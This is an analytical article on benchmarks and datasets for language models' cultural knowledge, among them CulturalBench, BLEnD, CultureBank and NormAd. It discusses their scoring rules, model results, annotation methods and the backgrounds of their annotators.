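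It is less clear why the surviving questions are difficult. One pilot question is about etiquette at a company dinner in South Korea. A tempting wrong option is to hold the glass with both hands when a *younger* person pours, but the custom applies when the person pouring is older. Someone who chooses this option may not know the custom, or may know it but have read too quickly.

### Scores by region

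The October 2024 results by region are averages across 18 models on the benchmark's stricter version, in which a model has to judge all four options correctly, so guessing would score about 6%. The last column is an estimate of how much one model's score could move up or down by chance, depending on which questions were chosen.

| Region | Questions | Average score (%) | Margin for one model (points) |
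|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 27 | 58.0 | 19 |
| South Asia | 106 | 52.3 | 10 |
| Western Europe | 96 | 47.1 | 10 |
| Southern Europe | 76 | 45.4 | 11 |
| South America | 150 | 38.2 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 115 | 37.6 | 9 |
| Middle East and West Asia | 127 | 33.6 | 8 |

Chiu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of web text about each region and to the many annotators AI developers have hired in places such as India. This is plausible, and the gap between South Asia and the Middle East seems too large to be due to chance alone. However, North America's lead is based on 27 questions.

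The questions also differ between regions because writers chose their own topics. Of the 35 questions about Italy, 15 are about food, while 19 of the 58 about South Africa are about religion. A low score could mean that models know little about a region, or that its writers were better at finding difficult questions. The vote also makes regions harder to compare, because it probably removes more of the questions about a country with many distinct peoples than about a uniform one.

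Nobody seems to have published CulturalBench scores for 2026 models. *CultureForest* (2026), a separate test of reasoning about cultural norms, gives some idea of how newer models do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on its easy questions, 51% on the medium ones and 57% on the hard ones. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 52% on the hard questions, so progress there has been modest. Regional differences also remain. Sonnet 4.6's scores on the hard questions differed by about 80 points between cultures.

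### BLEnD: collecting the answers first

In CulturalBench, voters see a finished question and choose among its options. For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues asked people open questions, collected their answers and then counted them. Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but they make agreement much harder to reach.

For BLEnD, at least two people from each of 16 countries and regions proposed questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed any that made sense in only one place and turned the rest into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They replaced "your country" with the name of each place and translated the questions. Because every place gets the same questions, BLEnD's scores are easier to compare across places than CulturalBench's. But it leaves out whatever is unique to one place, which is often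 what people there would mention first.

For BLEnD, five local people answered each question in their own words, giving up to three answers each. Reviewers from the same place removed answers that missed the point and merged those that meant the same thing, such as "sleep" and "go to bed". On average, the most popular answer had 3.16 votes out of five. A typical BLEnD question would therefore fail CulturalBench's threshold, but the comparison is not quite fair because people agree more readily when they choose from four options.

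For short-answer questions, Myung and colleagues count a model's answer as correct if it matches any answer they collected, even one given by a single person. Under the same assumptions as before, an answer that 20% of people would give has a 67% chance of being accepted when five people are asked, compared with 0.7% under CulturalBench's rule. BLEnD therefore gives credit for many minority practices that CulturalBench would reject, but it can also give credit for one person's odd habit.

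BLEnD's multiple-choice questions instead count the most popular local answer as correct, even if only two of the five people gave it, and use answers from other countries as distractors. Myung and colleagues removed questions for which every answer had just one vote. The distractors are realistic because people elsewhere gave them, but they may also be correct in the country being tested. Chiu and colleagues criticised BLEnD for never having people verify the final questions.

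In 2024, the 16 models tested averaged 79% on short answers about the United States and 69% on those about Spain. The average was 51% for Iran, 21% for Northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. The models had to answer in the local language, so a low score may partly reflect poor command of Hausa or Amharic. GPT-4 scored 32 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean. It often gave South Korean answers to the North Korean questions.

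The two benchmarks give different results on whether models outperform others on questions about their home region. In CulturalBench, the Chinese model Qwen-2-72b scored 50.7% on East Asia, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4o. In BLEnD, an earlier Qwen model had the highest score on China. The models and questions differed, but so did the language, since CulturalBench's questions were in English and BLEnD's questions about China were asked in Chinese.

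### The 2026 competition

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) expanded BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs for a competition between research teams. The 17 new sets mostly reuse the original questions, translated or adapted, with new answers from at least five local speakers each. Annotators also checked the multiple-choice questions and flagged those with more than one correct option, which partly addresses the criticism by Chiu and colleagues.

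Sixty-two teams submitted results. On the new short-answer sets, the winning team averaged 59.5% with a system that looked up relevant cultural information and passed it to GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction, which the organisers ran for comparison, also averaged 59.5%. In multiple choice, the winner scored 94.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 92.7%.

These are GPT-4.1's results for some of the new sets:

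| Place (local language) | Short answers, local language (%) | Short answers, English (%) | Multiple choice, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6 | 58.2 | 94.3 |
| Bulgaria (Bulgarian) | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Ecuador (Spanish) | 53.2 | 61.2 | 99.2 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

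Morocco comes last in all three columns, including the two in English, so the model probably knows less about Morocco than about the other places. The order of the other places depends heavily on the format. Ecuador is near the bottom for short answers in the local language but ties for first in multiple choice.

Part of the reason may be that foreign distractors are often easy to reject. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a report by one of the teams, includes a question about which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. The options are baseball, basketball, cricket and football. Someone who knows only that Ireland is in Europe would probably choose football. The question also doesn't specify whether "football" means soccer or Gaelic football, a distinction an Irish person would care about.

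The short-answer scores have the opposite problem, because the scoring software misses correct answers. It matches wording after removing accents and word endings. Ousidhoum and colleagues avoided software that compares meanings because similar answers, such as a croissant and a piece of cake for breakfast, can still be different foods. The matching was too strict in Persian, where human graders scored one team's answers 18 points higher than the software did.

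The software is also more likely to reject longer answers, even plausible ones. Al Ghussin and colleagues asked a model for a popular snack at an amusement park in Azerbaijan. Under a plain instruction, it answered "Somsa/Samsa". When told to answer for someone living there, it wrote a full sentence about pakhlava, a sweet pastry.

This makes some results on the original 2024 sets look suspicious. Two teams had perfect short-answer scores for China, and some scores for Ethiopia and Algeria were nearly perfect. A system that answers from general knowledge should lose some points to differences in wording. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that the developers of Gemini and GPT-5 trained these models on the published BLEnD data, so they base their main results on the new sets. The new sets are safer, although the questions have been public since 2024.

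The team Pinetree, which came third in multiple choice, told its model to prefer widespread everyday behaviour, to favour the nationally best-known norm where regions differ, and to ignore exaggerated stereotypes. These instructions suit the benchmark, which rewards predicting what most of five people said, but a model that asked users where they live might better serve those from regions with different customs.

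### Generalisations and clichés

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to the kind of question BLEnD asks. The answer to "What do young people from Spain usually drink at the night club?" is what linguists call a generic, a statement about a group that remains acceptable despite exceptions. People can reasonably disagree about generics, and Branco and colleagues argue that such questions invite stereotypes. They make the same criticism, in part, of CulturalBench because of questions like the one about Chinese utensils.

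The low agreement in BLEnD supports the first part of this objection. The most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five, which suggests that many of these questions have no single answer, and the scoring rule for short answers seems to allow for this. CulturalBench's vote removes generalisations that insiders dispute, but a stereotype they share about themselves would pass easily.

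There is also evidence that BLEnD can penalize clichéd answers. Myung and colleagues had people review GPT-4's wrong answers, and the reviewers judged 48% of those for Ethiopia to be stereotypical. For West Java, the model repeatedly answered food questions with seblak, a famous local dish, and lost points because local annotators had given other answers.

Branco and colleagues also criticise moving questions from one country to another, which led to a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. Annotators could mark such questions as not applicable, and if any did, Myung and colleagues dropped the question from the multiple-choice part for all countries. This deals with the most obvious cases, but not with questions that people can answer yet would never have thought to ask about their own culture.

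The third objection is that BLEnD always names the country, whereas people talking to a chatbot rarely do. To test how much this matters, Branco and colleagues wrote 327 questions about Portugal that do not name the country, such as what year "the republican revolution" took place. They compared this set, Tuguesice-PT, with 232 BLEnD questions adapted to Portugal. Each model answered both sets twice, once as written and once with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture.

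| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question only (%) | Tuguesice-PT, told to assume Portugal (%) | BLEnD-PT, question only (%) | BLEnD-PT, told to assume Portugal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Gervásio is a version of Llama trained further for European Portuguese. On Tuguesice-PT without the instruction, it beats Llama by 14 points, compared with under two on the BLEnD questions. Branco and colleagues take this as proof that their questions better distinguish models that specialise in a culture from those that do not.

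In the second column, where the instruction specifies that the questions are about Portugal, Llama does slightly better than Gervásio. The extra training therefore seems to have made Gervásio more likely to treat a question in Portuguese as a question about Portugal, without giving it more knowledge of the country. That is useful for people in Lisbon, but BLEnD tests a different ability. The instruction hardly changes the BLEnD scores because those questions already name the country.

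The low scores on Tuguesice-PT are partly by design as well. Under the annotation guidelines, ChatGPT and similar models should ideally get the questions wrong, so the set carries the same risk of bias as other tests written to make a model fail. Many of its sample questions can also be answered from an encyclopedia, such as who was the first king or how many World Cups the national team has won. Branco and colleagues count this as a weakness in other datasets.

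## Customs collected from text: CultureBank and NormAd

CulturalBench and BLEnD recruited people to supply cultural knowledge. Collecting what people have already written is cheaper. Earlier projects used fairly formal text. CANDLE (2023) extracted statements about cultures from C4, a huge collection of web pages, and CultureAtlas (2024) started from Wikipedia and followed links to related pages. Shi and colleagues argue that such sources miss much of everyday life and present customs as though everyone in a group followed them. For CultureBank, they used social media, where people describe their own experiences and contradict each other.

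CultureBank is mainly a knowledge base, and its test covers only 1,169 of its descriptors. The test uses none of the 11,236 descriptors from Reddit, and Shi and colleagues set aside most of the 11,754 from TikTok for training and tuning models.

### From comments to descriptors

For the TikTok part, Shi and colleagues downloaded 720,000 English comments from 2019 to 2023 on videos tagged #culturaldifference or #cultureshock. They then processed the comments mostly with software.

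| Step | Measured quality | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| A small classifier picks out comments about culture | 79% accurate on 100 comments | 400,000 comments |
| Llama-2-70B extracts who does what, and in which setting | 82% accurate across fields on 240 examples | 400,000 records |
| An algorithm groups similar records and drops groups of fewer than five | Silhouette score of 0.14 | 13,000 clusters |
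| Mixtral, another language model, summarises each cluster | 89.7% for fidelity, 96.6% for coherence | 13,000 descriptors |
| Software averages the comments' agreement scores | Not reported | 13,000 descriptors |
| Filters and human reviewers remove offensive or controversial content | One of the filters was 77% accurate on 117 examples | 11,754 descriptors |

These figures shouldn't be multiplied into a single error rate, because the extraction model could still reject a comment that the classifier had let through, and an isolated mistake is rarely matched by four similar ones. Repeated mistakes are more dangerous. If the model misreads a running joke about the British in the same way five times, the dataset can record the joke as a custom.

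The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. A score of 1 means they are clearly distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The score here is 0.14, so it is likely that some clusters mix several customs and that some customs appear in more than one cluster. The number of descriptors is therefore not a reliable count of customs either.

Four annotators then checked a random sample of 200 descriptors. For TikTok, they found 98.5% well formatted, 93.3% traceable and 84.5% meaningful, and the Reddit figures were similar. "Traceable" means that related information exists somewhere online. Shi and colleagues reasonably chose this standard because self-reported customs are hard to fact-check, but it doesn't show how many of the descriptors are true, since clichés are also easy to trace.

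The Reddit part started from 2.6 million comments about culture, of which Shi and colleagues processed a random 528,000 to save computing costs. Community and identity account for 19% of the Reddit descriptors but only 5% of the TikTok ones, while food and dining account for 2% on Reddit and 8% on TikTok. A model trained on the Reddit part would learn about different areas of life than one trained on the TikTok part.

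### What an agreement level measures

During extraction, the language model records a vote for each commenter, 1 if they agree with the custom and 0 otherwise, and these votes determine the agreement level. If two of five voters reject an answer, CulturalBench drops the question, whereas CultureBank would keep a custom with the same split at an agreement level of 0.6. That number is often the only record of the minority view, because the summarising model was instructed to include only the dominant opinion.

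In a cluster of five, however, a single dissenter changes the agreement level by 20 points. Even if the commenters were a random sample of the group, agreement by four out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99% for agreement in the whole group. With 40 out of 50, the interval would narrow to between 66% and 90%. Most clusters are small. In the test portion, 924 of the 1,169 descriptors are based on 20 comments or fewer.

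The dissenting vote may be an extraction error. The extraction model is right 82% of the time across all fields. If it is equally accurate on agreement, there is a 63% chance that it got at least one vote out of five wrong.

The commenters are also far from a random sample. They watched a video about cultural differences, could write in English and felt they had something to add. Many may be tourists, exchange students or emigrants rather than people living in the culture. An agreement level of 0.8 for a Japanese custom describes those who commented and does not show that 80% of Japanese people agree.

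The clustering algorithm might also separate "Japanese people tip" from "Japanese people do not tip", so Shi and colleagues added an optional step that turns negative statements into positive ones and reverses the vote. The result can be confusing. They refer to the tipping descriptor as "no tipping in Japan", and the commenters had probably just said that nobody tips. But the descriptor's full text says it is customary for customers there to try to tip, although this is rude or unnecessary in Japanese culture, and calls the practice highly controversial.

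The descriptor that tipping is not common or expected in Australia has an agreement level of 0.5. Perhaps half of the commenters disagreed, or perhaps they all agreed and the software reversed only some of their comments.

### Customs that surprise somebody

Searching for "culture shock" favours customs that people found surprising. Shi and colleagues warn that this bias may overemphasise striking differences, neglect ordinary life and reinforce stereotypes. The descriptors include Norwegians eating sweets only on Saturdays and Icelandic parents leaving babies outside to nap in the cold. Both customs are real, but what Norwegian children eat on an ordinary weekday is much less likely to appear. BLEnD's questions about ordinary snacks and school lunches come closer to covering such everyday habits.

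Whether a custom seems surprising also depends on the observer's own culture. Swedes have Saturday sweets too, so a Swede would have little reason to comment on the Norwegian habit. The customs in CultureBank are probably those that stand out to English speakers, because the comments are all in English.

Some descriptors are unsurprising or even uninformative. One describes Americans in France as experiencing culture shock and feeling confused by differences in lifestyle and food. In *Conceptual Cultural Index*, Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026) point out that neither CultureBank nor its predecessors record how specific each statement is to a culture. They propose having a language model estimate how common a practice is in the target culture, then subtracting its average estimate for other cultures. For Japan, taking milk out of the refrigerator should score close to zero, and lifting a small bowl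 to one's mouth should score higher.

In a test with 200 sentences about Japanese culture and 200 general ones, this index separated the two groups well with most of the five models tried. The index could help remove CultureBank's less informative statements, but it depends on a model already knowing what is common in each place, which is what cultural benchmarks are supposed to test.

### From a descriptor to a question

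To build the test, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 write examples for 1,000 descriptors and trained Mixtral on them to produce the rest. For each descriptor, the model writes a situation in which someone seeks advice, a persona for that person and a question. GPT-4 checks that the question is relevant to the custom but refers to it only indirectly, and Mixtral revises questions that fail.

For the Icelandic naps, the persona is a newcomer to Reykjavik from a warm country. Some colleagues plan to bring small children to an outdoor team event, and the newcomer worries about letting them play or nap in the cold. A model should explain that outdoor naps are normal in Iceland. The instructions forbid mentioning the custom in the question, but this example comes close to doing so by asking about naps in the cold.

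An answer's score is the probability GPT-4 assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer contains the original descriptor, and a model's score is the average over all questions. A score of 66 therefore doesn't mean that the model got 66% of the questions right. The average could come from a mix of high and low scores or from many middling ones.

These are the 2024 scores, divided by how many comments supported the custom:

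| Model | Over 50 comments (70 questions) | 20 to 50 comments (175) | Up to 20 comments (924) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 73.9 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 74.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.9 | 67.2 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 66.4 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.2 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 62.5 |

Every model did worse on rarely mentioned customs, with scores dropping 8 to 11 points between the first and third columns. The obvious explanation is that models have read less about these customs, but customs with many comments may also be broader, so an answer could more easily include them by accident.

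The narrow range of the overall scores is more worrying. GPT-4 was far more capable than Llama-2-7B, yet it finished less than four points ahead. It is hard to believe that their knowledge of other cultures was almost equal, so the test is probably poor at measuring the difference. Generic advice may earn partial credit everywhere, and good advice that leaves out the one expected custom loses points.

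### Gains from training on CultureBank

Shi and colleagues also used CultureBank to improve models. They first trained on the 9,402 descriptors set aside for this purpose, then on 2,000 questions that the model had answered badly, paired with answers written using the relevant descriptor. For the second stage they tried both ordinary fine-tuning on the good answers and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another.

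The gains were small. On CultureBank's own test, Mixtral rose from 66.9 to 67.5 with fine-tuning and to 68.7 with DPO. Llama-2-7B rose from 62.5 to 64.7. On GlobalOpinionQA, which compares a model's replies with survey answers from different countries, the fine-tuned Mixtral improved from 79.5 to 81.8.

Results were mixed on CultureNLI, where a model predicts whether Americans or Indians would say one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuned Mixtral gained 1.6 points on the American labels and 0.5 on the Indian ones. The DPO version, which had the best score on CultureBank, lost 3.6 and 5.4 points respectively. Llama-2-7B barely changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that CultureBank improves cultural awareness on other tasks, but these results support at most a slight benefit that depends on the training method.

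Two human annotators saw a bigger difference when they compared 50 answers for each pair of models. They preferred the DPO version to the original Mixtral 36% of the time and called 49% ties, which leaves 15% for the original. The fine-tuned version beat GPT-4 in 46% of cases and tied in 38%. However, the annotators also considered readability and relevance, and the trained models wrote shorter, more direct answers. Shi and colleagues add that the choice was sometimes hard, partly because the annotators did not come from the cultures in question.

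One published example shows that a culturally specific answer isn't always better. A health-conscious traveller asks how to enjoy European dairy products safely. GPT-4 gives ten general tips, including checking that products are pasteurised. The trained model recommends artisanal cheese shops in France, praises Parma ham, which is not a dairy product, and says that ageing raw-milk cheese eliminates any harmful bacteria. Its answer is more culturally specific, but the cheese advice is unsafe because some bacteria can survive ageing.

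Later work has also used CultureBank as training material. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), Locai Labs combined user questions, personas and CultureBank descriptors, and had the model Qwen 3 write culturally informed answers in British English. The report describes CultureBank as validated by members of the respective cultural groups, but Shi and colleagues report no such validation. Their annotators checked a sample for form, traceability and meaningfulness.

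### NormAd's stories about etiquette

NormAd begins with a cleaner source. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, took rules of etiquette from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on interviews with communities around the world and reviewed by community experts, religious leaders and academics. GPT-4 turned the rules into short stories that do not mention a country, each ending with the question of whether a character's behaviour was acceptable. After several rounds of automatic filtering, 2,633 stories remained. They have three possible labels:

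- **Yes** (943 stories). The character follows the rule. In a story for India, Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand.
- **No** (875). The character breaks it. In a story for Egypt, Michael empties his plate, although leaving a little food would show appreciation.
- **Neutral** (815). The rule has no bearing on the behaviour. In a story for Mexico, Alex shares lunch with a friend who has arrived unexpectedly, and the rule is about complimenting the food.

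Models judge each story three times: once given the rule itself, once given the country and a general value such as respect for the host, and once given only the country. The first task is mostly reading comprehension, while the last requires knowledge of the custom.

Human checkers again mainly tested faithfulness to the source. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India compared 300 stories and their rules with the text of the Atlas, and on average found about 84% of the connections valid. This check would not reveal whether the Atlas itself is wrong or out of date about Egypt. Rao and colleagues note that the Atlas covers only the dominant customs of each country. NormAd also has no equivalent of CultureBank's agreement level to show that some Egyptians do finish their plates.

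In 2024, GPT-4 judged 87.6% of NormAd's stories correctly when given the rule, although it may have had an advantage because it had written them. Mistral-7B scored 81.8%. The best models scored between 59% and 63% when given only the country and a value, and between 51% and 56% when given only the country. They did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, and did especially poorly on stories about gifts. In one story, Anna brings her host 11 roses, and the rule calls for an odd number other than 13. GPT-3.5 wrongly judged this unacceptable even when given the rule.

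Two Indian graduate students scored 95.6% on 480 stories when given the rule. People given the country and value scored 91.6%, but that figure comes from only 12 stories each for India, China and South Korea, judged by three students from each country. Nobody measured how well people do when given only the country.

Models struggled most with neutral stories. Even when given the rule, the better ones recognised only 42% of them, while people recognised 98%. Rao and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident and tend to agree that behaviour is acceptable.

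### The audit of the neutral label

In November 2026, Singh, Pathak and colleagues offered another explanation in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. A neutral label means that the rule does not apply to the story, but a model given only the country does not have the rule. In the Mexican example, the question then becomes whether it is acceptable in Mexico to share your lunch with a friend. "Yes" seems to be the right answer, but the scoring counts it as wrong.

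Singh and colleagues used a corrected release of NormAd with 2,615 stories, 797 of them neutral. They tested five small open models and two frontier models with seven versions of the question at each of the three levels of context, 21 prompts in all. These are the frontier models' results with the original question:

| Model and context | All stories (%) | "Yes" stories (%) | "No" stories (%) | Neutral stories (%) |
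|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rule | 92.8 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country and value | 71.5 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country only | 65.3 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rule | 89.5 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, country and value | 62.6 | 96.5 | 73.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, country only | 55.9 | 96.5 | 62.3 | 1.0 |

Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the data, so a model with perfect knowledge of etiquette that never answered "neither" would score 69.5%. Gemini came close to that limit, scoring 65.3% when given only the country, and was right on about 94% of the stories where a rule applies. GPT-5.6 Luna, also given only the country, recognised fewer than two thirds of the violations. The overall scores don't show this difference between the two models.

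The audit also separated the two judgements that the original question combines, whether a rule applies to the behaviour and whether the behaviour conforms to it. Singh and colleagues scored both on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the seven models, scores for judging whether a rule applies fell from 0.63 when the models were given the rule to 0.05 when they were given only the country, and scores for judging conformity fell from 0.88 to 0.53. The drop in conformity scores suggests that the low scores come partly from missing cultural knowledge, not only from the label.

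The original prompt offers "neither" as an answer without explaining it. Adding a definition helped models recognise neutral stories, but much less when they were given only the country. The share they recognised rose from 47% to 80% with the rule, from 14% to 50% with the country and a value, and from 5% to 17% with the country alone. The definition also made models worse at the other stories, by 13 points with the rule. Part of the gain came from telling models that they could answer "neither", because a sentence that allowed this answer without defining it raised the share to 66% with the rule.

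Asking the two questions separately worked for the frontier models but not for the small ones. When shown the rule, the small models were on average 38 points more likely to say it did not apply if a character had broken it than if a character had followed it. For example, they might say that a rule against passing food with the left hand was irrelevant to a story in which someone did so. When Gemma-4B, one of the small models, wrote a short explanation before answering, its gap shrank from 56 points to 15.

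Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two judgements separately. They did not have people relabel the stories, and they tested only two frontier models, so it is hard to tell whether size, training or something else explains why these differ from the small models. Rao and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. They had rewritten 219 of the neutral stories in a corrected release issued before the audit, but a model given only the country still cannot identify which rule is supposed to be irrelevant.

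## Who the annotators are and which places they cover

NormAd has stories about 75 countries, but the workers who checked them against the source came from only three. A dataset can therefore include questions about Egyptian life without involving Egyptians in writing the questions, supplying the answers or checking the result. Covering a country is easier than involving its residents, since software can write questions about any country, while somebody has to find, persuade and usually pay the residents.

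### Four ways to qualify as an insider

The main datasets have quite different rules about who may speak for a culture.

- **CVQA.** Annotators had to be fluent in the language and accustomed to the culture of the place. Romero and colleagues found them through their own contacts among linguists and language-technology researchers.
- **CulturalBench.** Chiu and colleagues selected people by nationality and by where they mainly lived before the age of 18. They recruited them on Prolific, a platform where people take part in online studies for money.
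- **BLEnD.** Myung and colleagues wanted native speakers who came from the place and had lived there for more than half their lives. They used Prolific for eight of the 16 places and recruited people directly for the others.
- **CultureBank.** There was no rule. Shi and colleagues took comments from anyone who had written in English about cultural differences.

A Nigerian citizen who grew up in Kano, in northern Nigeria, moved to Britain at 20 and is now 45 would qualify as an annotator for CulturalBench because of her citizenship and childhood there. She would not qualify for BLEnD because she has spent more than half her life abroad. CVQA has no team for her, since its only Nigerian language is Igbo and most people in Kano speak Hausa. Her TikTok comments might end up in CultureBank whether they were about Nigeria, Britain or Japan. A German who has lived in Kano for 25 years and speaks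 good Hausa may well know more about the city today than she does, but he would not qualify for either CulturalBench or BLEnD.

None of these rules is clearly the best. A childhood in a country prepares someone to answer questions about festivals and school lunches, but CulturalBench also has questions about workplaces, and the woman from Kano has never worked in a Nigerian office. BLEnD's rule is less strict for young people than it looks, because a 24-year-old needs just over 12 years in the country, and all of them could be childhood years.

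Some of BLEnD's annotators for North Korea, where insiders were hardest to reach, also failed to meet its rule. Three of the five had spent less than half their lives there, and all five were over 40. Their answers may describe the country as it was some time ago, so a model could lose points for a more current answer.

### The people behind the answers

Romero and colleagues report that 36 of CVQA's 76 annotators answered an anonymous questionnaire. About 89% of these respondents had lived in the country concerned for more than 16 years, about a third were women, and the largest age group was 18 to 30. If 32 of the 36 had lived there that long, the share among all 76 could be anywhere from 42% to 95%. The share is probably near the top of that range, because teams recruited people who knew the place well, but the questionnaire can't confirm it.

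The number of annotators matters as well as their background. CVQA's guidelines allowed at most three annotators per country-language pair, and the average annotator accounts for about 136 questions, so one person's interests can shape a whole subset. CulturalBench prevents this by limiting each writer to between three and seven questions, depending on how many writers were available. The 3,600 questions that Chiu and colleagues first collected must therefore come from over 500 people.

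For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues published the most detailed figures. These are some of them:

| Place | People who answered | Women (%) | Under 30 (%) | Always lived there (%) | Master's degree or doctorate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 119 | 46 | 13 | 76 | 16 |
| United States | 87 | 43 | 37 | 55 | 18 |
| Greece | 86 | 45 | 50 | 86 | 34 |
| China | 59 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 54 |
| Iran | 50 | 56 | 48 | 8 | 52 |
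| Indonesia | 40 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 48 |
| Northern Nigeria | 5 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Ethiopia | 5 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Assam | 5 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| West Java | 5 | 40 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| North Korea | 5 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Only one of the 59 Chinese annotators had always lived in China, and more than half had a postgraduate degree. They all passed the residence test, but they look more like graduates who have moved abroad than like the Chinese population. The same is true of the Iranian and Indonesian annotators, whereas the British and Greek annotators had mostly stayed in their home countries. Low scores on China and Greece could therefore have different causes, even though both sets of answers come from the same platform under the same rule.

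In places with five annotators, each person also has more influence on the data. Each Prolific annotator answered a batch of 30 questions, so one unusual respondent in Britain affects only a small part of the British data. In Assam, the same five women answered all 500 questions. If one of them misjudges what is normal there, her view is one of five on nearly every question, and adding more questions would not reduce her influence. All five Ethiopian annotators were men, and four had a master's degree. Their answers about what families there like to do with a child at the weekend included running, washing clothes and cleaning the house, and Ethiopian mothers might have answered differently.

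Myung and colleagues acknowledge that five people per question is few and that the five sometimes came from the same area. They add that most of the language experts who helped build the dataset were academics with good English. That is also true of CVQA, whose annotators worked from English guidelines and translated their own questions.

### Pay, credit and the wish to be finished

The incentives differ too. Romero and colleagues offered co-authorship to anyone who contributed at least 100 validated questions or managed several subsets. Researchers value co-authorship highly and have a reason to work carefully because their names are on the paper, but it is of little use to someone outside research, such as a shopkeeper. The threshold also rewards quantity, because a third easy question about the same picture counts as much as a hard question about a new one.

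Chiu and colleagues paid CulturalBench's annotators according to Prolific's guidance, which they say is above local wage requirements. Myung and colleagues paid more than Prolific's ethical standards require and applied the same standards to the people they recruited directly.

BLEnD's instructions let annotators say that they didn't know an answer, but warned that overusing this option could get their work rejected. Someone who had never heard of a famous track and field athlete from their country therefore had a reason to guess. Guesses damage the benchmark because BLEnD accepts any answer that even one annotator gave to a short-answer question. On average, one annotator per question reported not knowing the answer, but the true number is probably higher.

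CultureBank's commenters were not paid and did not know that their comments would be used in a dataset, so they were not writing to please a researcher. However, nobody asked them where they were from, and the people who later compared the models' answers often did not belong to the group in question. For some groups, neither the commenters nor the evaluators may have been members.

### What CulturalBench's demographic figures show

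Chiu and colleagues report their annotators' age, sex, ethnicity and student status by region, using figures from before the vote removed any questions. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 2,650 entries, although one person may have filled in several questionnaires.

| Region | Share of annotators (%) | Share of final questions (%) | Women (%) | Under 30 (%) | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
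| North Africa | 5.2 | 4.4 | 31 | 69 | 53 |
| Southern Africa | 5.5 | 5.7 | 76 | 40 | 41 |
| West Africa | 2.3 | 2.0 | 35 | 47 | 42 |
| North America | 9.3 | 3.2 | 50 | 27 | 13 |
| East Asia | 5.3 | 14.3 | 69 | 48 | 30 |
| Northern Europe | 2.5 | 3.7 | 53 | 15 | 9 |
| Western Europe | 7.8 | 7.7 | 30 | 51 | 27 |

The makeup of the annotator groups differs greatly between regions. Nearly everyone in the North African group was under 40 and two thirds were men, whereas three quarters of the southern African group were women. One sample question asks how Moroccans show respect to their grandparents, but hardly any of the people who voted on such questions can have been grandparents. If young men in Casablanca and older women in Fez follow different customs, the vote will favour the young men's version or remove the question.

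Of the annotators for northern Europe, 61% were Asian and only 35% were white, which is odd because no country there has an Asian majority. The table may contain a mistake. A special panel could also explain the figures, since Chiu and colleagues recruited extra annotators from particular groups for some questions about the United Kingdom, but they do not mention an Asian panel. Until this is explained, the northern European answers deserve some caution.

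East Asia also stands out, with 14% of the final questions but only 5% of the annotators. Each person there may have answered more questions, or more of the East Asian questions may have survived the vote. If each person answered more, fewer people answered each East Asian question than each question about other regions. North America has a larger share of the annotators than of the questions, perhaps partly because of the additional panels for groups such as African Americans.

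### How recruitment decides which places get in

Chiu and colleagues started with a list of regions based on population and number of native speakers, then dropped every region with fewer than ten active annotators on the survey website Prolific, because they needed five people to vote on each question. Whether a country is included therefore depends partly on how many of its people have signed up to Prolific. This rule is practical, but it removes the places that are hardest to learn about by other means. People in those places probably also write less on the rest of the English-language internet, where models get much of their knowledge.

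For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues could not find suitable annotators on crowdsourcing platforms for Algeria, Azerbaijan, Assam, Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria, West Java, North Korea or South Korea. They recruited people directly instead, so the dataset covers these places, but with only five annotators each. The shortage for South Korea is surprising, since CulturalBench has 41 questions about it. Whether a platform has enough annotators evidently depends on the exact requirements and when they are recruited, as well as on the country.

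Personal networks had a similar effect on CVQA, which covers seven Latin American countries and little-studied languages such as Breton and Minangkabau. Its European languages include Breton and Irish but not German, Italian or French. This list would be a poor choice to represent Europe, but it makes sense for a project that depended on volunteers and wanted to include neglected languages.

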